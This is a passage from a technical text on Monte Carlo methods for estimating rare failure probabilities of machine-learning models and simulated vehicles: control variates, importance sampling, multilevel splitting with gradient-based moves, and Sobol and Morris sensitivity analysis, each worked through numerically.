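A control variate is a second quantity, calculated on the same inputs, whose mean is already known. If its average in the sample is too high, the main result is probably off as well, and the tester can correct for it. With f for the main result, g for the control and μ_g for the control's known mean, the corrected estimate is

f̄ − c(ḡ − μ_g),

where the bars denote averages over the N runs. The correction is zero on average, so it introduces no bias for any fixed c. The best c is the covariance of f and g divided by the variance of g. The variance then becomes

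V_f(1 − ρ²)/N,

where V_f is the variance of f and ρ is the correlation between f and g. Using u as the control for u², whose mean was the first example, gives c = 1 and ρ² = 0.9375. Averaging u² − u + 1/2 instead of u² therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 16.

For a large neural network, the control can be a surrogate, a much faster model trained to imitate it. Suppose the large model fails on 1% of inputs, the surrogate fails on 1.2%, and both fail on the same 0.8%. A million runs of the surrogate measure its failure rate quite precisely. Both models then run on the same 10,000 inputs, where the large one fails 110 times and the surrogate 130 times. The surrogate's failure rate here is 1.3% rather than 1.2%, so the sample evidently contains slightly too many difficult inputs. The best c is 0.66, which gives a corrected estimate of 1.10% − 0.66 × (1.30% − 1.20%), or about 1.03%.

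The variance is about half that of the uncorrected estimate. If a surrogate run takes a thousandth of the compute of a large-model run, the million extra runs add 10% to the compute. The surrogate's errors don't bias the result, whereas using the surrogate alone would have given 1.2%.

A surrogate can approximate the score well and still be a poor control for failures. In the running example, a surrogate with the score (3x₁ + x₂)/√10 has a correlation of 0.89 with the real model's score, which is enough to reduce the variance of the estimated mean score by a factor of five. At t = 3, though, the surrogate fails on only 44% of the inputs that make the real model fail, and the variance of the estimated failure probability falls by 19%. A surrogate for rare failures has to be accurate near the boundary, where it usually has little training data.

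Testing two models on the same questions uses the same principle. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of this effect cancels out in the difference between them.

### Choosing which test items to label

Sometimes running the model takes little compute, but a person has to check each answer. Active selection uses the model's outputs, or a surrogate's predictions, to choose which items to label.

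Suppose a classifier has sorted 100,000 unlabelled photographs. It assigns high confidence to 90% of them and is wrong on 1% of those. It assigns low confidence to the other 10% and is wrong on 30% of those, so its overall error rate is 3.9%. Labelling 1,000 photographs at random would estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.61 percentage points. The allocation rule for strata would assign about 660 labels to the high-confidence group and 340 to the low-confidence group, which lowers the standard error to 0.43 points. Simple random sampling would need about 2,000 labels for the same precision.

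The tester has to weight the two groups' error rates by 90% and 10%. Without the weights, the tester would estimate an error rate of about 11% from the 1,000 labels. Labeling only the photographs the classifier is unsure about is also risky, because a classifier can be confidently wrong, for example on a kind of photograph missing from its training data. In this test, only the random draws from the confident group could reveal such errors.

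## Estimating rare failures

At t = 4.5, plain sampling needs about 29 million runs to estimate the running example's failure probability with a relative error of 10%. Rare-event methods make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate for this.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours failures, then weights each result to correct for the change in distribution. Multilevel splitting approaches failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the previous one. Both methods can greatly shorten a test, but they can also give an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

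### Importance sampling

Let q(x) be the density of the proposal distribution, from which the tester actually draws. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] w(x) q(x) dx, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The last integral is an average over draws from q, so the estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1[s(xᵢ) ≥ 0].

If an input is a thousand times as likely under q as under p, its weight is 0.001, so a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

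The precision depends on how much the weighted results vary. Let R be the average of w(x)² 1[s(x) ≥ 0] over draws from q, divided by P². Then

relative error = √((R − 1)/N).

R can't be less than 1, and it equals 1 for the proposal

q*(x) = p(x) 1[s(x) ≥ 0] / P,

which is the input distribution restricted to the failing inputs. Every draw from q* fails and has a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the right answer. Nobody can use q* directly, because writing it down requires P, but it shows what a good proposal should resemble.

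In the running example, the most probable failing input is the one nearest the origin, where x₁ and x₂ are both 3.18. The tester can keep the normal distribution and centre it on that point. Writing z for (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the weight is

w = exp(t²/2 − tz).

Half of the draws now fail. A failure exactly on the boundary has a weight of 0.00004, and one at z = 5 has a weight of 0.000004. For this proposal, R = e^(t²)(1 − Φ(2t))/P², which is about 6.1, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 510 runs instead of 29 million.

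For a neural network, the tester first has to find a failing point near the clean input, which is what an adversarial attack does. In the earlier linear model with 784 features, the attacker's step of length 2 is eight standard deviations of the noise. Centring the proposal at the end of that step gives 10% error in about 930 runs, while plain sampling would need more than 10¹⁷.

Structural engineers sometimes estimate the failure probability without sampling. If the boundary of the failing region is flat, the probability is Φ(−β), where β is the distance to the nearest failing point in standard deviations. This first-order reliability method is exact for the linear model, but a network's boundary is usually curved. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) compares its attack-guided proposals with this method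 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Tit and Furon acknowledge that their approach depends on the attack working well and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

### The cross-entropy method

A tester without access to gradients can learn the proposal from samples instead. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, starts with a family of distributions q_v and looks for the member closest to the ideal q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

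∫ q*(x) ln( q*(x)/q_v(x) ) dx.

Only q_v depends on v, so minimising this integral means maximising the average of ln q_v(x) over failing inputs. For normal distributions with a fixed variance of 1 and an adjustable mean v, ln q_v(x) is a constant minus ‖x − v‖²/2. The best v is therefore the mean of the failing inputs, which the tester estimates from weighted draws:

v = Σ w(xᵢ) 1[s(xᵢ) ≥ 0] xᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ) 1[s(xᵢ) ≥ 0].

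At the start there are usually no failures to average, so the method uses the highest-scoring tenth of the draws in their place. With very large samples, the running example would go as follows:

1. The top tenth of draws from the input distribution have z ≥ 1.28, and their mean is 1.75. The proposal moves there.
2. The top tenth of the new draws have z ≥ 3.04. Their weighted mean is 3.32, which becomes the next centre.
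3. More than a tenth of the draws from this proposal exceed 4.5, so the method can average actual failures. Their weighted mean is 4.70.

About 510 fresh draws from the last proposal then give the estimate with 10% error, the same number as for the proposal centred on the nearest failing point. The learning stage also requires runs for the three earlier samples.

### Missing a failure region

Suppose the model in the running example also fails when z is −4 or less. This region has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the overall failure probability to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. A tester who doesn't know about the region draws 510 inputs from the proposal centred on z = 4.5. The probability that any of them lands below −4 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. She will report a failure probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10%, but the true value is ten times higher.

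Her proposal meets the formal requirement. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states it for simulated car accidents: q must be positive wherever an accident has positive probability. A normal density is positive everywhere, so her estimate is correct on average. But it is correct only because of tests that nobody will ever see. About one test in 200 trillion would include an input from the other region, and that input's weight of more than a trillion would put the estimated failure probability in the billions.

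Testers often check their weights by calculating the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size (ESS) is N if all N weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For a failure probability, the sums in the ESS should include only the failing draws. In the running example, 510 draws then give an ESS of about 84, which matches the relative error of 10%. Including the successes would reduce the ESS to only a handful, because the largest weights belong to draws well short of the failure boundary, which add nothing to the estimate.

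The check works well when the proposal reaches the right region but samples it badly. If the tester centres the proposal too deep among the failures, at z = 8, then 57% of tests with 510 draws contain no failure with z below 5, where 92% of the failure probability lies, so their estimates are much too low. But in these tests a single draw usually supplies more than half of the total weight, which is a clear warning.

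The missed region at −4 produces no such warning sign. All the weights are small, the ESS is 84, and repeating the whole test gives nearly the same answer. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of error, the underestimation of rare failures, as extremely hard to detect.

Drawing some of the inputs from the original distribution p limits how large the weights can get. If a tenth of them come from p, no weight can exceed 10, so estimates in the billions can't occur. But 51 draws from p are still very unlikely to land in a region with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Running attacks from many starting points and centring part of the proposal on each failure they find is more likely to help.

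Mangal and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy. Their algorithm uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with whole sets of inputs at once, to find flat-sided regions that together are certain to contain every failure. The regions also contain inputs that do not cause failures, so the algorithm samples within each one to estimate how much of it fails. For a large network, however, the regions may cover so much of the input space that sampling within them is hardly better than plain sampling.

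Having many inputs causes a further problem, because the weight is then a product with one factor per input. Suppose a fitted proposal has the right centre but is 10% too wide in each of 784 independent normal inputs. Each input multiplies the average squared weight by only 1.015, but all 784 together multiply it by about 160,000, and the number of runs needed grows by roughly the same factor. Fitting hundreds of means and variances from samples does not avoid this problem, but shifting the centre along one direction does, as in the linear model.

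### Multilevel splitting

For this reason, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method for neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) and used multilevel splitting, which needs no weights. The idea comes from Kahn and Harris (1951), who copied the simulated neutrons that got deep into a shield. Suppose a tenth of the neutrons get halfway through, and a tenth of those get out. Of 1,000 neutrons, 100 reach the middle. Splitting each into ten copies gives 1,000 again, and about 100 of these get out. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, based on about 100 escapes instead of the ten expected without splitting.

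For a machine-learning model, the score takes the place of depth in the shield. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

P = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Copies of a neutron soon separate because each has its own random collisions, but copies of an image stay identical and get the same score every time. The tester therefore has to change the copies at random while preserving the distribution they represent, which is the input distribution restricted to scores above the current level.

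The Metropolis-Hastings method does this. From an input x, it proposes a nearby input x′ with density g(x′|x). If x′ scores below the level, the sample stays at x. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability

min{ 1, p(x′) g(x|x′) / (p(x) g(x′|x)) }.

Suppose the proposals are symmetric, so that g cancels, and x′ is half as probable as x. The method accepts every proposal from x′ to x and half of those from x to x′. Since there are twice as many samples at x as at x′, equal numbers move in each direction and the distribution stays the same.

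Arnaud Guyader and colleagues published an adaptive version in 2011 that sets the levels as it goes. Keeping a tenth of the samples each time, the steps are:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and calculate their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, or at zero if at least a tenth already fail.
3. Record the share of samples at or above the level and discard the others.
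4. Draw N copies at random from the survivors, and give each copy M Metropolis-Hastings moves.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

In the running example, the levels would fall close to these values of z:

| Level | z at least | Share kept | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
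| 4 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.0000034 |

If the samples at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be approximately the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ) over the levels, where N is the number of samples per level and pₖ is the share kept at level k. The first five levels contribute 9/N each and the last about 2/N, for a total of about 47/N. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 4,700 samples per level, or about 28,000 in all.

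The moves add far more runs, because each proposed move requires running the model. With 1,000 moves per sample at five levels, the total rises to 23.5 million runs, not much below the 29 million for plain sampling. With 100 moves per sample, it is 2.4 million. Splitting's advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer, because making failures ten times rarer adds only one level. For a failure probability of 10⁻¹², splitting with 1,000 moves per sample would take about 120 million runs, compared with 10¹⁴ for plain sampling.

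Splitting also works better with the second failure region. If the score measures closeness to the nearer region, the top tenth of the first round already contains samples on both sides, and later rounds continue from both groups. Splitting can still miss a small pocket of failures if the score stays low until the input is almost inside, because the score then doesn't guide samples toward the pocket.

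The terminology varies. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), a paper on communication networks, uses "fixed-level splitting" when the levels are chosen in advance and "adaptive multilevel splitting" when they are chosen from the samples. Structural engineers commonly use "subset simulation" for the same staged calculation combined with random moves like those above. A companion paper, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), notes that the fixed-level estimate is correct on average under ideal independent sampling.

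### Splitting applied to neural networks

Webb and colleagues brought adaptive splitting to neural networks. A network may have no failing inputs, and the levels would then approach zero forever, so they had to add a stopping rule. Their program stops when the product falls below a chosen minimum and reports a failure probability of zero.

They first tested it on a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Researchers in formal verification, who prove mathematically whether a failing input exists, had supplied 500 properties for it. The network could violate only 172 of them. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples, kept a tenth at each level, and gave each sample 1,000 moves. For comparison, they ran plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property.

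Both methods correctly gave an estimate of zero for all 328 properties that the network couldn't violate. Splitting found violations of all of the other 172, while plain sampling missed eight. A splitting run typically took about 3 seconds and a plain sampling run about 3 minutes. Where failures were common enough for plain sampling to estimate them well, their estimates agreed closely.

If splitting finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that no violation exists. Such estimates were correct 328 times here, but on a network small enough for formal methods to determine whether violations exist.

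Webb and colleagues also tested larger models, fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They allowed each pixel to vary within a limit and estimated the failure probability as they reduced that limit. At the larger limits, plain sampling was feasible with five billion draws, and splitting produced similar estimates in a few minutes instead of twenty. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images, and splitting needed more moves to reach comparable accuracy on them.

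The largest network had about two million parameters and classified CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Memory limited the test to 300 samples. By the formula for ideal sampling, 300 samples would give a relative error of about 42% for a failure probability of one in a million. That is easily accurate enough to tell 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁸, though it would be poor for a common failure rate. The estimates again agreed with plain sampling where plain sampling was feasible, and took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling.

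Webb and colleagues also followed a digit classifier through training meant to make it provably robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1. Its estimated robustness to changes of 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds. A test at 0.1 would not have revealed this decline. The formal method used in the training ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, so it could not check either result.

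Webb and colleagues recommend their method for failures that arise by chance, because it can miss failing inputs that an attacker would find. They also suggest replacing the simple random moves with moves that use the network's gradient, and this change proved very important.

### How many moves are enough

In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021), Tit, Furon and Rousset replace one sample at a time. They remove the sample with the lowest score, copy one of the others, and move the copy at random while keeping its score above the removed sample's. With N samples, each replacement multiplies by about 1 − 1/N the probability that a random input scores above the removed sample. Under ideal sampling, the number of replacements needed to reach a failure of probability P has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/P).

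This can be used to test whether P is below a limit. With two samples and P = 10⁻¹⁰, reaching failure takes 46 replacements on average, and there is at most a 1% chance that it takes 64 or more. A tester who makes 64 replacements without reaching failure can conclude with 99% confidence that P is below 10⁻¹⁰. At 40 moves per replacement, this takes about 2,560 runs, while plain sampling would need 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same conclusion. Two samples are far too few to estimate P, but they are enough for this test because deciding whether P is below an extremely low limit requires much less precision.

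The guarantee assumes that each replacement is an independent draw from the inputs above the current score. A finite number of moves only approximates this, and with two samples, every new sample starts as a copy of the other. Results on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, suggest that the approximation can fail. Tit and colleagues compared their method, using a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, with a formal verifier on 225 combinations of network and property. The sampling method certified all 107 cases that the verifier certified, plus nine that the verifier did not.

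Tit and colleagues count these nine as false positives and attribute them to a limit that was too high. That would require failures with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a failing region that small would span, on average, about 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range. Such a region is possible, especially as a thin sliver, but it seems at least as likely that the samples did not reach the failures in 40 moves. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, but they also used the same kind of moves, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

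Two years later, the same researchers found strong evidence that simple random moves are often inadequate. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) compares them with moves that use the gradient of the score. A Langevin move steps towards higher scores, adds random noise, and then applies the Metropolis-Hastings rule to correct the distribution. Hamiltonian moves take several gradient-guided steps in a row, carrying momentum from one to the next.

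These moves need a smooth target, which a sharp level doesn't provide. The 2023 method therefore defines V(x) as the amount by which the score falls short of zero, and samples from densities proportional to

p(x) exp(−βV(x)).

At β = 0 this is the input distribution. As β grows, inputs far from failure become less probable, and in the limit only failures remain. The program raises β in stages. At each stage it averages exp(−(β_new − β_old)V(x)) over its samples, and the product of these averages replaces the product of shares.

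For a digit classifier with a failure probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Webb's method needed at least 500 moves per sample to estimate that probability correctly, and with fewer moves its estimates were much too low. The gradient method needed no more than ten. For an ImageNet classifier with a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸, Webb's method gave an estimate of zero even with many samples and moves.

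The reference values for these networks came from a long run of the gradient method itself, so they are not fully independent evidence. But the gradient methods also did better on a linear model whose failure probability was known exactly. Their advantage was large at a probability of 10⁻¹² however many runs were used, but at 10⁻⁶ it was small and disappeared as the number of runs grew. Langevin moves did about as well as the more complicated Hamiltonian ones.

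The low results have the same cause as the missed region in importance sampling. Tit and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average. They attribute underestimation to a long upper tail, meaning that most runs come out too low and a rare run comes out far too high. A tester can guard against this by repeatedly doubling the number of moves until the estimate stops rising.

That check suggests that some of the 2021 certificates may be wrong. On ImageNet, the earlier method used two samples and 20 random moves per replacement. It certified up to 81% of images as having a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁵, using about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per image on average. In the 2023 experiments, using ten random moves clearly underestimated the failure probability of one ImageNet classifier, although those experiments used at least 64 samples.

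The gradient method can't test a random forest or any other model without a gradient, and its guarantees hold only as the number of samples grows without limit. Its rule for raising β keeps the effective sample size constant, but Tit and colleagues concede that this measure relies on assumptions that are hard to verify.

### Extrapolating from common results

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, avoid sampling rare failures altogether. Their method runs the network on about 1,000 perturbed copies of an image and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class. It then fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often they would exceed a threshold such as 60%. (A wrong answer below the threshold doesn't count as a failure, on the grounds that the system can warn its operator when confidence is low.)

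In one example, the values had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a failure probability of about 4%.

This method is extremely efficient if the distribution is normal. The score in the running example is normal, and 1,000 runs would estimate the failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to within a factor of about 1.6, even with no failures in the sample. But Levy and Katz found that the values passed a test for normality on only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For the others, they applied a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each value y with (y^λ − 1)/λ and chooses λ to make the result as close to normal as possible. With this step, the method gave an answer for about 90% of the images in one experiment and 82% in another, and reported that it had failed on the rest.

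The normality test can't guarantee the soundness of the result, contrary to what Levy and Katz say, because 1,000 values contain almost no information about events that happen once in a million runs. Suppose a score is normal with its mean five standard deviations below the threshold, except that once in 10,000 runs something different happens and the model fails. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such run. The sample would then look normal, and a normal distribution fitted to it would give a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times too low.

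They in turn make the fair criticism that a few large weights can distort an importance sampling estimate, but they apply it to Webb's and Tit's methods, which use splitting and have no such weights.

RoMA's main finding is that failure rates differ between classes. In a test that took 37 minutes, the average failure probability was 2.9% for images of cats and 0.6% for trucks. Each class had about a million runs, so counting the failures would have estimated these averages precisely, without extrapolation. The difference between classes is useful to know because the maker of a traffic-sign reader may want a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

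### Crashes in simulated traffic

Driving is one of the main applications of these methods because crashes are rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in a single time step between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. The simulated input is the whole sequence of random choices that other drivers make. The proposal makes dangerous choices more common, and the weight is the probability of the sequence under normal traffic divided by its probability under the altered traffic.

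*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system this way, including the neural networks that interpret its sensors. Adaptive importance sampling estimated the probability of an accident on a highway 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. Arief and colleagues later trained a neural network to construct the proposal and reported needing up to 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. These gains are useful when every run simulates a car in traffic, but they are far smaller than the factor of 57,000 in the running example, where the failures fill one simple region that the tester can locate exactly.

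Large gains are harder to achieve in long simulations. Suppose the proposal raises the probability of hard braking from 0.001 to 0.01 in every time step. The average squared weight then grows by 0.8% per step, or by a factor of about 3,500 over 1,000 steps. The tester can limit this growth by altering the traffic only at the few moments when a crash is close. *TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulator, is designed to produce more crashes per mile while keeping the estimated crash rate correct on average.

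Splitting suits such simulations well. A program can save the state of the traffic when two cars come dangerously close and restart from it several times with different random numbers. The random numbers make the copies diverge, as they did for Kahn and Harris's neutrons, so the tester doesn't need Metropolis-Hastings moves. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls for importance sampling or splitting whenever a test runs the car's actual software in simulation, because millions of plain runs take too long even on a computing cluster.

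### Newer methods

Recent work on splitting mostly changes the moves, the score and the amount of computation per run, which are the parts that limit the method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) combines adaptive levels with Langevin moves, so gradient-based sampling has spread beyond image classifiers.

*SCARCE* (2026) addresses failures for which nobody can write down a useful score. Its main example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to break its safety policy. A reply either breaks the policy or doesn't, with no obvious measure of how close a harmless reply came to breaking it. The method learns a score from data and then uses subset simulation. It also bounds how far the running estimate can rise above the true probability, which protects against false alarms. However, the learned score could steer the samples away from a kind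 of failure missing from its data, which would make the estimate too low.

To reduce the computation each run requires, *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) uses a series of increasingly accurate approximations to a model. It starts with the failure probability of the least accurate one and adds a correction for each more accurate one. Two successive approximations can differ on whether an input fails only if its score is close to zero, so the method samples only such inputs. This requires a known limit on the difference between the two approximations' scores. Such a limit is often known for numerical simulations, but usually not for a surrogate for a neural network.

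## Finding which inputs drive the output

An engineer who knows that a model fails once in 10,000 runs still doesn't know what to fix. Changing one input at a time and watching the output, the obvious form of sensitivity analysis, can miss an important input completely.

### Changing one input at a time

If Y = x₁x₂ and both inputs start at zero, changing either one alone to 5 leaves Y at zero, so neither seems to matter. Changing both to 5 raises Y to 25. A tester who started at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 and changed one input at a time would conclude that x₁ matters and x₂ doesn't.

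*Monaco*, a paper on a software library for Monte Carlo analysis, adds a geometric argument against varying inputs one at a time. If each of k inputs ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester moves them separately from the centre, the tested points enclose only 1/k! of the space, which is less than one part in three million for ten inputs. Random points don't fill the space either when there are hundreds of inputs, but their more important advantage is that all the inputs change together, so interactions show up in the results. In a 2019 review cited by the paper, only 41% of the studies presented as sensitivity analyses varied the inputs together over their whole range.

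One-at-a-time changes are more informative when the model has a simple structure, as a fault tree does. In *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study*, Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle (1979) multiplied and divided the failure probabilities in WASH-1400 by factors of up to 100, singly and in some combinations. Making any one safety system, or any one class of component such as valves, 100 times more reliable cut the risk to the public by less than half, so no single system or class could have contributed much more than half of the risk.

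Raising a system's failure rate can change the risk much more than lowering it. If a system contributes 10% of the risk, making it 100 times more reliable removes at most that 10%, but making it 100 times less reliable multiplies the total risk by almost 11. Parkinson and colleagues saw more benefit in checking that the most sensitive systems kept to their assumed failure rates than in refitting existing reactors.

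Their rankings also depended on the starting values. In one of the two reactors, the failure of a check valve contributed most to public risk. Yearly tests would make that failure about ten times rarer and drop it to third among the events that start accidents.

### Dividing the variance

For two independent inputs, we can split the output in the same way as for Latin hypercube sampling:

Y = μ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + r(x₁, x₂).

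As before, μ is the mean and r the interaction. In symbols, g₁(x₁) = E[Y | x₁] − μ, and likewise for g₂.

These parts are uncorrelated. g₁ and g₂ depend on different independent inputs. If we hold x₁ fixed and average r over x₂, we get E[Y | x₁] − μ − g₁(x₁), which is zero by the definition of g₁. Since r averages zero at every value of x₁, it can't be correlated with g₁, and the same argument applies to g₂. The variances therefore add:

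Var(Y) = Var(g₁) + Var(g₂) + Var(r).

With d inputs, there is one such term for every group of inputs, or 2ᵈ − 1 in all. Nobody wants to read that many numbers, so analysts usually report two Sobol indices for each input. The first-order index is the share of the variance that the input causes alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The total index adds all the interactions that involve the input. It equals the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is fixed:

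S_Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all inputs except xᵢ) ] / Var(Y).

Let Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent standard normal inputs. The average of Y for a given x₁ is x₁, so g₁ = x₁, and likewise g₂ = x₂. The interaction is x₁x₂. Each of the three parts has variance 1, so Var(Y) = 3 and both first-order indices are 1/3. The interaction includes both inputs, so both total indices are 2/3. The first-order indices add up to 2/3 because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices add up to 4/3 because they count it twice.

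The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of xᵢ. The change for a particular value can be very different from this average. If x₁ is −1, then Y is −1 whatever x₂ is, and no variance remains. If x₁ is 1, then Y = 1 + 2x₂, whose variance of 4 is larger than the original 3.

An input with a total index of zero can be held at any typical value without changing the output, so the tester can drop it from the analysis. A first-order index of zero doesn't justify dropping an input. In Y = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and nonzero variance, both inputs have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

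### Estimating the indices from two matrices

Estimating E[Y | x₁] directly would take a separate set of runs for every value of x₁. A scheme named after the statistician Andrea Saltelli avoids this by reusing the same random numbers:

1. Draw two independent tables of inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. Call the result Cᵢ.
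3. Run the model on every row of A, B and all the tables Cᵢ.
4. Calculate the variance V of the outputs for A.
5. To get the total index of input i, average the squared differences between the outputs for A and Cᵢ, row by row, and divide by 2V.
6. To get the first-order index, do the same with B and Cᵢ, and subtract the result from 1.

One row for Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ might look like this:

| Table | x₁ | x₂ | Y |
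|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | −0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C₁ | −0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The rows of A and C₁ differ only in x₁, so the difference between 2.0 and 0.2 comes entirely from changing x₁ while x₂ stays at 1. The average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance, so step 5 divides by two. B and C₁ share only x₁. If x₁ determined the output by itself, their outputs would always be equal and the first-order index would be 1.

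Tables A and B and the d tables Cᵢ each take N runs, so the total is N(d + 2). With N = 1,000, ten inputs take 12,000 runs and 784 pixels take 786,000. In the example, N = 1,000 gives each index an error of roughly 0.05. That is accurate enough to find the main inputs, but an input with a true first-order index of 0.01 could easily get a negative estimate.

The tester can estimate first-order indices from existing runs. She sorts the runs by xᵢ, groups them into bins, and divides the variance of the bins' average outputs by the overall variance of the output. The same N runs work for every input. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Xiao, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs by processing the samples in batches, which needs much less memory. The paper also shows that the usual equal-probability bins can bias the indices considerably,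 even in large samples. Small indices need caution because the bin averages differ by chance. With 50 runs per bin, an input with no effect would get an index of about 0.02.

### Screening many inputs

When N(d + 2) runs are too many, the tester can first use a cheaper method to discard inputs that hardly matter. Max Morris published the most common one in 1991. It changes one input at a time, but from many starting points:

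1. Put all the inputs on a common scale and choose a random starting point.
2. Change one input by a fixed step Δ and divide the change in the output by Δ. The result is the input's elementary effect at that point.
3. Without undoing the change, move the next input, and continue until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat from several random starting points.
5. For each input, calculate the average size of its elementary effects, ignoring their signs, and their standard deviation.

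Each round takes d + 1 runs, so ten rounds with 784 pixels take 7,850 runs, a hundredth of the number needed for the Sobol indices above. In Y = x₁x₂, the elementary effect of x₁ equals the current value of x₂. The average effect is zero if positive and negative values cancel across rounds, which is why step 5 ignores the signs. A large standard deviation shows that an input's effect depends on its own value or on the other inputs. Morris's method ranks inputs but doesn't measure their shares of the variance.

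*A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) used Morris screening and Sobol indices on two models that find names in social-media text, to check whether information density affected performance more than other structural features did. The two methods gave consistent results for both models. This agreement is only modest support, because both methods normally vary the features independently, and features of real text tend to vary together.

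### Which inputs cause the failures

Variance can be the wrong measure for rare failures. Let Y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is standard normal and x₂ is 20 with probability one in 10,000 and zero otherwise. The model fails when Y reaches 10. The variance of x₂ is about 0.04, so its Sobol index is only 4%, and an engineer relying on the indices would work on x₁. But practically every failure comes from x₂. Fixing x₁ at zero would leave the failure probability at one in 10,000, whereas fixing x₂ at zero would reduce it to about 10⁻²³.

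One remedy is to calculate the indices for the pass/fail result instead of the score. This identifies x₂ in the example above, but the indices are often hard to interpret for rare failures because most failures need several inputs to be extreme at once. In the running example at t = 3, each input has a first-order index of about 0.06 and a total index of about 0.94. In the earlier version with weights of three and one, x₂ causes only 10% of the score's variance, but its total index for failure is about 0.55, and the total index for x₁ is nearly 1. If the engineer has a particular improvement in mind, estimating the failure probability again with that improvement in place is more useful.

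In Monte Carlo filtering, a simpler method, the tester divides the runs into those that failed and those that passed, and compares the distribution of each input in the two groups. A common measure of the difference is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. In the version with weights of three and one, at t = 3, the failing runs have an average x₁ of 3.1 and an average x₂ of 1.0, while both averages are close to zero in the passing runs. The comparison needs no extra runs, but it needs failures, and 10,000 plain runs would produce only 13 or 14. Multilevel splitting can produce more, as can importance sampling if the tester keeps the importance weights.

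Filtering can miss inputs that matter only in combination, and it can flag inputs that have no effect. If a model fails exactly when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, each input has the same distribution in the failing runs as in the passing runs, so the tester would have to compare pairs of inputs to notice their effect. Among 784 inputs that have no effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 39.

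### Inputs that depend on each other

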